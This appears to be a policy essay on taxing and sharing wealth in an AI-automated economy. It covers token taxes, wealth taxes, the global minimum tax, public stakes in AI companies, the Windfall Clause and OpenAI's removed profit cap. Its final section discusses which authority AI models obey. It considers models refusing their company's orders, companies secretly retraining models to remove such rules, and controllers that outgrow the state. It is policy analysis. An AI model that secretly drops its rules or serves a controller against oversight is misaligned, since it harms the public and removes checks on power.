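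Taxing computing power or robots directly would make sense in the second stage, but Korinek and Lockwood think that in the first stage it would mostly discourage companies from building useful machines.

### Why the best savers could own nearly everything

A consumption tax could pay for pensions even while a few families came to own almost all the capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel argue that ownership is likely to become this concentrated if AI and robots can fully replace workers and governments do nothing about it. They think Thomas Piketty was wrong to say that wealth had always tended to concentrate this way, but that he will probably be right about the future.

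So far, wages have limited how much the rich can gain by saving. A worker has little use for a second hammer, so when the rich buy more hammers, each hammer earns less and workers become more valuable. Robots would remove this limit, because the rich could also buy robots to use the extra hammers.

The wealth gap between two families who start out equally rich could then keep growing forever. Suppose both earn 30% a year on their wealth, but one saves 90% of its income and the other saves half. Their fortunes grow by 27% and 15% a year, so after fifty years the first family is about 143 times as rich as the second. Nobody in the second family can catch up by working hard, and the first family's share of their combined wealth approaches 100%.

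Real families would start out with unequal wealth. Trammell and Patel say that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and that many poorer households hold much of theirs in a house, which is no use for building robots. Rich investors can also buy into private companies that are closed to everyone else. These companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

### Taxing wealth, inheritances and land

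Trammell and Patel recommend a tax on capital, with a rate that rises with wealth. In the example of the two families, a yearly tax of about 9.4% on the thriftier one would stop it from pulling further ahead. They concede that this would do more damage than a similar tax today, because an automated economy grows by saving and building, and the tax falls on the families who save most.

A tax on large inheritances should do less to discourage saving. People care less about their heirs' money than their own, and about half of what they leave is money they had expected to live long enough to spend. But an inheritance tax is collected only when people die, so it would raise little from billionaires who lived for centuries.

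Taxing land and minerals can't make them shrink or move abroad. But a landlord who can rent out a field for $1,000 a year will abandon it if the tax is $1,100. Taxes on natural resources therefore can't raise more than the income from them, which Trammell and Patel put at about 5% of all income. They consider this far too little to stop inequality from growing. But if output grew a hundredfold, 5% of it would be enough to pay everyone on Earth $50,000 a year.

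In January 2026, Trammell and Patel added a note about the economists' case for taxing consumption instead. They agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, would be efficient in a fully automated economy. But it would not prevent the best savers from eventually owning all the capital. They want ownership to stay widely spread because they think power depends on ownership.

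A consumption tax is therefore probably better than a wealth tax if people are afraid of poverty, because it slows growth less. But people have a good reason to accept slower growth and tax wealth if they fear that a few owners will stop obeying the government that sends out the cheques.

Trammell and Patel also mention a more unusual idea: requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth every year, as American foundations must. The thrifty family could then no longer save 90% of its income. A government could combine this rule with a consumption tax to raise revenue from the required spending.

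### Robot factories can move

If a country taxes capital heavily, the capital may go abroad. Companies rarely move an existing factory, but they can let it wear out and build the next one in another country.

Trammell and Patel give an example of an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. The investor leaves the old capital where it is and puts all new investment in the other country. At a return of 5% a year, it takes most of a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the capital. At 30%, it takes about a year and a half. Old capital also loses value faster than it used to. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year.

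Full automation would make it even easier for companies to move, because they would no longer have to build where they can find workers with the right skills. Robots could run a factory in an empty desert, and perhaps at sea or in space, where no government collects taxes.

Rich countries can still put pressure on tax havens. In 2010 the United States passed a law imposing a 30% tax on payments from America to foreign banks that hid their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. This worked because Switzerland depended on America far more than the reverse. But Trammell and Patel worry that an automated tax haven could attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it. They think the world would need a global tax on capital, but are not very hopeful about getting one.

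Some taxes are easier to avoid by moving than others. Alder can avoid a tax on profits by moving its data centres, or at least by reporting its profits in another country, and its founder can avoid a tax on her wealth by moving abroad herself. A consumption tax is harder to avoid because it applies where the customers live, and Alder's millions of customers won't move abroad to avoid a small tax.

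### A tax on every token

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax of this kind on AI itself. Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and many companies charge by the token. A token tax adds a percentage to that price. If someone in Greece spends €20 on AI and the tax is 10%, Greece gets €2, even if the model runs in Texas and the company books its profits in Ireland.

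The tax would apply only to final use. A bank that runs a chatbot for its customers would pay nothing, because taxing businesses' use of AI would discourage them from producing more with it. Small AI companies would also be exempt.

The cloud company that runs the model would help collect the tax by counting the tokens, checking the AI company's figures and reporting the total to the government. If it couldn't verify the count from outside the model, it would charge for the number of tokens such a model typically uses, an idea borrowed from Norway's norm taxes. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the model. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has yet made the first two methods reliable. For example, many models write long chains of reasoning that the customer never sees, which makes their tokens hard to count from outside.

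This system works best if the cloud company and the AI company are separate. But Google, Meta and SpaceX run models on their own chips, so no separate company would check their tax returns. The system also misses anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. Irwin and colleagues suggest a worldwide register of advanced chips to find these users.

They also consider taxing the calculations that a model performs, which might be easier to measure. But if a company's model could produce the same answers with half as many calculations, the company would pay half as much tax on a product worth just as much to its customers.

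The bigger weakness of a token tax is that it covers little. If AI designs, builds and delivers a car, the buyer is paying for a car rather than for tokens, so the tax raises nothing. An ordinary consumption tax would cover both the car and the chatbot. A token tax might be useful as practice while people still use AI mostly by talking to it, but it could hardly replace taxes on wages once AI makes nearly everything.

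### What the number of companies changes

Irwin and colleagues warn that AI companies might pass a token tax on to their customers. How much they pass on depends partly on how many companies there are. The table uses a textbook model in which AI costs $20 a unit to supply, and customers buy one fewer unit for each $1 rise in price, until they stop buying at $100. Each company decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given.

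| Number of companies | Price per unit | Total rents (one company = 100) | Price increase after a $6 tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | 100 | $3.00 |
| 5 | $33.33 | 56 | $5.00 |
| 1,000 | $20.08 | 0.4 | $5.99 |

A single company passes half of the tax on to its customers and pays the rest out of its rents, whereas a thousand competitors have almost no rents, so their customers pay nearly all of it. A tax on rents would raise a lot from one company, over half as much from five, and almost nothing from a thousand. If the five companies secretly agreed on prices, the treasury would have more rents to tax.

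The rents that disappear with competition mostly become lower prices. This helps customers, but people with no income can't take advantage of cheap AI unless someone gives them money. With a thousand companies, the government would have to raise that money mainly by taxing consumption.

Some of the rent may also move to whatever is still scarce. If a thousand AI companies all need chips from one manufacturer, the manufacturer can raise its prices until it earns much of the rent that they no longer earn. That helps the country where the manufacturer has its factories, but other countries would have trouble taxing the manufacturer. Owners of land with a good electricity supply might gain too, and they can't move the land to avoid a tax.

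Five companies are also much easier to find than a thousand, and a small team of inspectors could study their accounts all year. But each of the five would be important enough to negotiate directly with the finance minister, and could offer to build its next data centre in the country in return for a lower tax rate. A single company could ask for even more, because the government would have no other AI company to deal with. A small AI company among a thousand doesn't have this influence, but it can move abroad without the government noticing.

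No tax works equally well in all three cases. With one company or five, a high tax on rents is best in theory, but these companies are also the most able to fight it. If their owners spend only a tiny part of their wealth, the government will need a tax on capital too. With thousands of companies, a consumption tax would be more reliable, because it doesn't depend on high profits or on where companies are headquartered. Taxes on land are useful in every case, though they may raise only a few percent of income.

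### A minimum tax with an American exception

The global minimum tax is the best test so far of whether countries can work together to tax companies that can move. It is meant to ensure that large multinationals pay at least 15% on their profits in every country where they operate. More than 60 countries had adopted it by August 2026, according to GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

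Suppose Birch books $1 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%. Bringing the rate up to the 15% minimum would add $100 million in tax. The low-tax country can collect this money itself. If it doesn't, the country where Birch has its headquarters can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where Birch operates can share it. A tax haven therefore gains little by charging less than 15%, because other countries will collect the difference.

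On 5 January 2026, the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the negotiations agreed to a large exception (Göbel and Behrens, *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package for global minimum tax agreed*). For financial years starting in 2026 or later, neither the headquarters rule nor the backup rule applies to companies with American parents (EY, 2026). Those companies still owe the tax if the low-tax country chooses to collect it. At the time of the agreement, no other country had qualified for the exception (Alvarez & Marsal, 2026).

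The Trump administration had demanded the exception, according to Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026). The official reason, according to Mayer Brown (2026), was that American law already taxes these companies' domestic and foreign profits adequately. This argument has some merit, since American companies generally pay at least 14% tax on foreign income and 21% on domestic income, according to Armitage and Perez (2026) in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*. Before 2018 the rates were 0% and 35%, so moving profits abroad used to save them far more.

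The exception covers all five leading AI developers. Their foreign profits are still taxed, but if a low-tax country doesn't collect the missing tax, the other countries where they operate can no longer collect a share of it. Those countries could tax sales to their own residents instead, as a token tax would. Armitage and Perez report that the United States has used tariffs and threatened a retaliatory tax to discourage taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues expect the same opposition to token taxes, and suggest that a group of countries, such as the EU, introduce them together.

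Dozens of countries have agreed on a minimum tax of 15%, far below the 50% of profits that a parliament might want. If one country charged 50% and its neighbours charged 15%, a company could save 35 cents on every dollar of profit by moving. The minimum tax rules also exempt part of the profit that companies earn from staff and physical assets in a country. This protects ordinary factories, but an AI company might also benefit if it put a very large data centre in a low-tax country, even if few people worked there.

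Having all the main taxpayers in the United States makes coordination harder for other countries, but it should make collection easier for the American government if it wants the revenue. Armitage and Perez think the government currently cares more about helping American companies compete. Its tax agency's staff fell by 27% during 2025, to about 74,000.

### California's billionaires

In November 2026 California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of each resident worth over $1 billion. Most of the money would have gone to healthcare. The tax would have affected about 250 people, according to Dolan and Iyer's *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires*. The healthcare workers' union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion.

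California voters rejected Proposition 40, a wealth tax on billionaires, by 52.8% to 47.2%. Billionaires had spent $378 million against it (Hwang, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*, 2026), while the campaign for it raised $33.5 million (CalMatters, *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*, 2026).

If the tax had raised $100 billion, the average billionaire would have paid $400 million. Together, the billionaires spent less than 0.4% of that $100 billion on defeating it. The average Californian would have gained about $2,500 worth of public services, which is hardly enough to make anyone fund a campaign. Any tax on a few large AI owners would have the same problem, because each owner would have far more at stake than each person who stood to benefit.

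Money may not have been the only reason the tax failed. The governor opposed it, and so did the teachers' union and Planned Parenthood's state organisation, which normally side with the tax's supporters. A Stanford study cited by CBS News found that the tax might raise only about $30 billion, and that billionaires who had already left had taken about $540 billion with them, or 30% of the wealth the state hoped to tax. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were among those who left, and Brin gave $102 million to the campaign against the tax.

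The state's analysts were less worried about departures. According to Head Topics' *California billionaires tax fails* (2026), they estimated that the tax would raise tens of billions of dollars, and that the state might lose less than $1 billion a year in income tax if rich people moved away. At that rate, the losses would take at least thirty years to cancel out a $30 billion gain.

In theory, a single surprise tax on existing wealth is very efficient, because people can't change how much they have already saved. But Korinek and Lockwood consider it impractical, since people see it as confiscation and don't believe the government will do it only once. A union's proposed tax in California would apply to people who lived there on 1 January 2026, so that they couldn't avoid it by leaving later, but the union announced the proposal before that date, which gave them time to leave.

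Voters were more supportive of taxes on high incomes. WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* reports that Washington kept a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million, Colorado adopted higher rates for high earners, and California extended a tax increase on incomes above $371,000. Those taxes affect many more people, and the Washington and Colorado campaigns cost far less. But these taxes would miss most of an AI founder's gains, because a rise in the value of shares isn't taxable income until the founder sells them.

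Californians also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property. The legislature can't overrule it. The union plans to try again in 2028, but it would also have to persuade voters to lift the ban, and more of the people it wants to tax may have moved by then.

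## Public stakes in AI companies and promises made in advance

California's billionaires defeated a tax that supporters had announced months before the vote. People who owned the AI that did most of the world's work would have far more money to fight a tax, and might not need to win a vote. Some writers and politicians therefore want to settle the public's claim while AI companies still depend on courts, customers and staff.

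### Cheap to promise, expensive to keep

Suppose Alder's founder promises that if her company ever earns $10 trillion a year, the public will get half. She thinks there is a one in a hundred chance of this, so the promise costs her nothing today and may never cost her anything. It might also please her staff and reassure regulators. But if the company does earn that much, she will owe $5 trillion a year, and she could spend less than that on lawyers or robots to help her avoid paying.

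A court can make her pay only if it still has power over her when the money is due, no matter when she signed. Signing early helps more if it gives the public something that doesn't depend on her later cooperation. She can break a promise of money by doing nothing, but if the public already owns half of Alder's shares, she would have to take them away, and the other shareholders may then worry about losing theirs.

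### Cash, a public fund or shares of your own

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares plans for sharing money, based on who controls the capital under each plan. It does not address how governments would raise the money. The table shows three of these plans.

| Plan | Who owns the shares | Who can vote them | Who could stop the payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income, paid in cash | Private investors | Private investors | The government, or companies that refuse to pay tax |
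| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | The state | The government, or whoever controls the companies |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen | Each citizen, if the shares carry votes | Whoever controls the companies, or a government that confiscates shares |

A citizen who gets cash can influence the companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. A public fund that owns shares can also vote as a shareholder, and it keeps its right to dividends if a company moves abroad. Citizens who own shares themselves hold these rights directly. The government might forbid them to sell the shares, so that they don't part with them cheaply as many Russians did in the 1990s.

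People could also use a cash income to buy shares, but Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might provide the shares anyway. First, many people would save too little. Second, concentrated ownership may endanger everyone, including those who did save. Third, a large fund can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers, and can cast millions of people's shareholder votes together.

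Trammell and Ho also imagine giving each citizen a switch that can shut down a particular machine. A tenth of citizens could then stop a tenth of production, much as striking workers do. Trammell and Ho grant that this could be immensely risky, and mention it mainly to show how far control could go.

They think cash payments might last too, because rich countries still support old and disabled people whose work has little market value. This is reasonable evidence, but most taxpayers who pay for pensions expect to be old one day, whereas the owners of an automated economy wouldn't expect to become poor.

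If a single controller can ignore the courts, all three plans depend on its goodwill, because it can ignore a share register as easily as a tax bill. Shares are more useful with five controllers. Birch's founder needs the courts to protect his own shares from Alder, so he has a reason to want the courts to protect the public's shares too. With thousands of companies, a fund could own a little of each, and no single company's refusal would matter much.

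### What Alaska and Norway do with their oil money

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals into a permanent fund. The fund invests the money in shares, bonds and property. Politicians may spend its earnings, but they would need another constitutional amendment to spend the principal. Since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend.

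By 2016 low oil prices had left Alaska short of money, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the Permanent Fund dividend. Each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued, but Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the formula in state law did not oblige politicians to pay the full amount. The fund's principal was left intact because the state constitution protected it.

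Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and also owns stakes in oilfields and in the oil company Equinor. The money goes into a fund that the central bank manages. The government spends part of the fund on its ordinary budget, including hospitals and pensions, rather than paying citizens directly. It aims to take about 3% of the fund a year on average, which is roughly the return it expects after inflation. This limit is an agreement among the main parties, not a law, and they have broadly kept to it.

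Norway's fund invests only abroad. With few exceptions, it may not hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares, so it earns money from thousands of companies but controls none of them. It also depends on foreign courts. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Norway decided to sell the fund's Russian shares, worth about $3 billion before the war, but Russian restrictions prevented the sale.

### Five per cent of OpenAI

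In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government 5% of the company. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that, under the proposal, other leading American AI companies would give similar stakes and the shares would go into a fund like Alaska's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that this would let the public share in the gains from AI.

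In autumn 2026 OpenAI hoped investors would value it at $1.4 trillion. A 5% stake would then be worth $70 billion, or about $205 for each US resident. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* reports that OpenAI had to accept a lower valuation, which reduces the figure to about $183. These figures are the total value of each person's shares. If a fund paid out 5% of its value each year, $205 worth of shares would give each person about $10 a year.

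The stake could still become valuable. To pay every American $50,000 a year at the same 5% payout, a fund would need $1 million per person, or about $342 trillion. A 5% stake would be worth that much if the companies were worth $6,840 trillion, which would be about seven months of world output if output grew a hundredfold. So a small stake might support Americans in a world transformed by AI, but it would do little for people who lost their jobs before then and nothing for foreigners.

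Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a public relations stunt or an attempt to win the government's favour (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). The shares would be worth the same whatever OpenAI's motive, but a company that decides how much to give away will probably give little.

The plan had made little visible progress by October. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that President Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies but said of taking shares in them, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing a stake in the company.

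A deal would probably also need an act of Congress. The government got its stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel under an existing law on chip subsidies, and Axios notes that no such law covers AI developers. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but they are short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, according to figures in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump and the Democrats would therefore have to agree on a plan.

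### A tax paid in shares

Some Democrats and their allies want far more than 5%. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, by the tax lawyer Reuven Avi-Yonah, discusses a plan by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for large AI companies to pay a new tax in shares. If Alder has 100 shares, it can pay a 50% tax by creating another 100 and giving them to a public trust. This costs Alder no cash, but each old share now represents half as much of the company.

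Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill based on this idea in June 2026. The largest AI companies would make a one-time transfer of half their shares to a public fund, and new companies would do the same when their annual AI sales reached $200 million. Companies with other businesses would have to separate those from their AI business. Sanders expects the fund to hold $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year. If the whole payout went to residents in cash, each would get about $1,020 a year, but the bill would spend some of it on public needs such as healthcare and housing.

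A half share of the company resembles the parliament's tax on half of the profits, but it is harder to dodge. If Alder tells its shareholders that it made $100 billion, it can't tell the treasury that it made nothing, because the treasury is one of the shareholders. Alder also gains nothing by booking its profits in Ireland.

Avi-Yonah doubts the revenue mainly because AI companies rarely pay dividends. The fund would have to sell shares to get cash. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, its half of Alder would fall to 30% of the company after ten years. The remaining shares might be worth more than the original half if Alder grew fast enough, but the public would have less say in what the company did. Alder might also pay its founder an enormous salary, or sell its best models cheaply to another company she owned. The fund would need good lawyers or enough votes to stop her from doing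 either.

### Profits without votes, and votes without profits

Owning half of a company doesn't always mean having half of the votes. Suppose Alder's founder owns 10% of the shares but has 60% of the votes, because her shares carry extra votes. The table shows what would happen if Alder created new shares for the public.

| What the public receives | Public's share of profits | Public's votes | Founder's votes |
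|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, in ordinary shares | 5% | 2% | 59% |
| Half, in shares without votes | 50% | 0% | 60% |
| Half, in ordinary shares | 50% | 31% | 42% |
| Half of every kind of share | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Bearer-Friend and Polcz want companies to pay with every kind of share they have, as in the last row. The founder could then no longer outvote the public, although the public would still be just short of a majority of the votes. In the Intel deal, by contrast, the government got nearly 10% of the company but no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

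Avi-Yonah thinks control matters more than revenue. He wants the government to have a "golden share", which gives its owner special rights, such as a veto over certain decisions, however few other shares it owns. The American government has one in US Steel. Representative Pramila Jayapal would give the public a say without ownership. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, which would require AI companies to get a federal charter, renew it every ten years, and give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate. She has not yet introduced it as a bill.

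A public veto could stop Alder's founder from moving its data centres abroad, but it wouldn't give anyone an income. Non-voting shares might pay dividends for years, but the founder could end them by reinvesting all of the profits. If people fear both poverty and a founder who defies them, they need both a veto and shares.

### Would a government restrain a company it profits from?

A government with shares in Alder would lose money if it banned Alder's most dangerous product. Suppose the ban reduced Alder's value by $100 billion. With a 5% stake, the public fund would lose $5 billion, or about $15 per American. With a 50% stake, the loss would be about $146 per American, and a minister who had promised voters a dividend might prefer to delay the ban until after the election.

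Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which gives the government a financial reason to help such companies grow. But governments already have such a reason because, as the economist Dean Baker has pointed out, a 21% tax on company profits works much like a 21% share of the company. Governments also regulate things that bring in revenue. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* points out that governments both tax and tightly control cigarettes, and that Britain promoted electric cars despite its large revenue from fossil fuel taxes.

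Trump's case also shows that a government can be reluctant to regulate without owning any shares. He told TIME (2026) that regulators "can put you out of business" when the government did not yet have a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic to protect.

A stake in only one company could cause more trouble. The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* cites the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who asks which company would get a contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. Cato opposes such stakes in general, but the question is a good one. A government that owned half of Alder and none of Birch might give Alder every contract, eventually reducing the number of controllers from five to one.

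Equal stakes in all five companies would remove that temptation but create another. In the earlier example of prices and rents, five competing companies earned 56 in total and a monopoly earned 100. A fund that owned half of each company would therefore gain if all five merged. Customers would lose $2 for every extra $1 of profit, and the public would get only 50 cents of that dollar back. A government that cared about the whole public would forbid the merger, but fund managers whose job was to increase the fund's value would want to allow it.

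If there were thousands of small companies, the fund would have little to gain from protecting any one of them. If there were only one, the state and the company might become so dependent on each other that nobody would be left to restrain either. Independent managers and a low limit on voting shares, as in Norway, reduce these conflicts, but the limit also gives up the control Avi-Yonah wants.

### The Windfall Clause

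Companies could also promise to share their profits without giving anyone stock. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a binding commitment to give away a substantial part of any extremely large profits. They measured these profits relative to world economic output, so an ordinary successful company would owe little or nothing. They argued that American company law would probably allow directors to sign, since the promise would cost little at the time and could earn goodwill.

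Suppose such a clause takes nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. In 2025, a company with profits of $100 billion would have owed nothing, and one with profits of 2% of world output would have owed about $247 billion, or $30 for each person on Earth. If world output grew a hundredfold and one company's profits were a fifth of it, that company would owe each person about $98,000 a year.

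That last company would have a very strong reason not to pay. It could split itself into twenty companies that each earned 1% of world output, reducing the total bill from 6.8% of world output to 0.18%. A well-written clause would forbid this, but somebody would have to sue to enforce it, and a company with a fifth of the world's income might be more powerful than the court.

The clause would therefore require the largest payment if there were one winner, which is also when it would be hardest to enforce. With five signatories, a trust set up to receive the money could sue one of them in a court that the other four still obeyed, but all five would gain if they agreed to ignore the clause. With thousands of competitors, no company would make enough profit to owe anything.

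### How OpenAI's cap came off

OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it was a non-profit that needed private investment. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, considered this about as socially responsible as an AI company could be. He guessed that the aim was to fund a basic income, though OpenAI had never said clearly how the non-profit would use the money.

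OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and removed the cap on investors' returns. Investors now hold ordinary shares. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and the power to appoint the board.

The foundation does better under the new arrangement unless OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable. If investors had put in $10 billion, all capped at 100 times their investment, they could receive up to $1 trillion.

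| Total paid out to owners | Non-profit's part with the cap | Non-profit's part with 26% of shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The real investors had different caps, and the table leaves out the foundation's right to extra shares. But the public gave up the most in the case the cap was meant for, where a company earns a large part of the world's income.

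The people who wanted the cap gone were well organised, while the public, which was supposed to benefit from it, had no contract with OpenAI and could not sue. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have gone to court but instead negotiated conditions, including the foundation's continued control of the board. Elon Musk, an early donor, sued OpenAI, but Avi-Yonah reports that he lost because he had waited too long. OpenAI was far from able to defy a state at the time, so the cap was eroded by entirely legal means.

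Alexander thought in early 2025 that people worried about permanent inequality should first try to push AI companies back towards OpenAI's old model. He considered this more promising than a wealth tax, because many powerful people were already campaigning for one and losing. A new cap would probably last longer if outside parties, such as the attorneys general or a public trust, had to approve any change to it.

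### Letting the whole world buy shares

Most of these plans would benefit Americans or leave the money to a foundation. In 2025 Nick Bostrom proposed "Open Global Investment". Under this plan, private companies would develop advanced AI under rules set by their host government, and people, funds and governments everywhere could buy their shares. A country that owns part of the likely winner has less reason to start a rival project or to sabotage the leader. Bostrom also likes the plan because it relies on existing company law and property rights rather than on a new world authority.

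Anthropic's planned share sale is a small step in this direction. In early November the company expected to raise more than $80 billion, partly from small investors and foreigners, according to Asianet Newsable. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, that would be about 6% of the company. The founders' special share would still give them a majority of the votes on general matters.

The plan does nothing for people who can't afford shares, unless their governments buy some for them. Critics also object that it would make the huge fortunes of founders and early investors look legitimate, even if those people had endangered everyone by building the technology. Governments could tax the largest fortunes more heavily, but a tax close to 100% would defeat the plan because nobody would want the shares.

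Another worry is that investment speeds up AI. A government can mostly avoid this by buying existing shares on the stock market, since the money goes to the previous owner and not to the company.

Foreign shareholders would face the same problem Norway had in Russia. If five American companies dominated the world economy, a teacher in Kenya who owned shares in them would depend on American courts. As long as the United States needed other countries, it would have a reason to respect her shares, because those countries could confiscate American property in return. It would lose that reason if it became a singleton. If there were AI companies in many countries, she could spread her savings among them, and no single government could take everything.

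### Whom the AI obeys

Shares and contracts need someone outside the company to enforce them. Under Alexander's suggestion, the AI itself would do some of the enforcing. AI companies write documents that describe how their models should behave, and he wonders whether anyone is asking the government to check if those documents instruct the models to side with the company in a conflict. He thinks a polite letter from the White House could persuade companies to have their models side with the US government instead. He expects this to be "an easy sell now", with enormous consequences later.

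Suppose Alder's founder tells her AI to send the profits abroad before parliament can tax them. An AI that put the government first would refuse and pay the tax office. Parliament wouldn't need bailiffs, and the number of robots Alder owned would matter much less.

But the document would have to say who "the government" is. If it named the president, he would command the AI of all five companies without a coup, and could become the only controller. If it named the law as judges interpret it, the AI would have to decide what to do when the president ignored a judge. A narrower rule seems safer. The AI should never help anyone evade a tax that a court has upheld, but should take no other orders from the state. A president couldn't use that rule to send robots after his opponents, though he might still abuse it if he controlled the courts.

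Someone also has to check that the AI follows the rule, because a company could secretly retrain it. With five companies, the government could inspect each one, and the four that paid their tax would willingly report a fifth that didn't. A single controller that had outgrown the state could change the rule whenever it liked. If millions of people ran their own open-weight models, many would remove the rule within days, but ordinary tax inspectors could still collect from most of them.

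The rule would also protect only the government it named. If American models obeyed the US government first, a German parliament that wanted half of Alder's profits would have to persuade that government as well as Alder.
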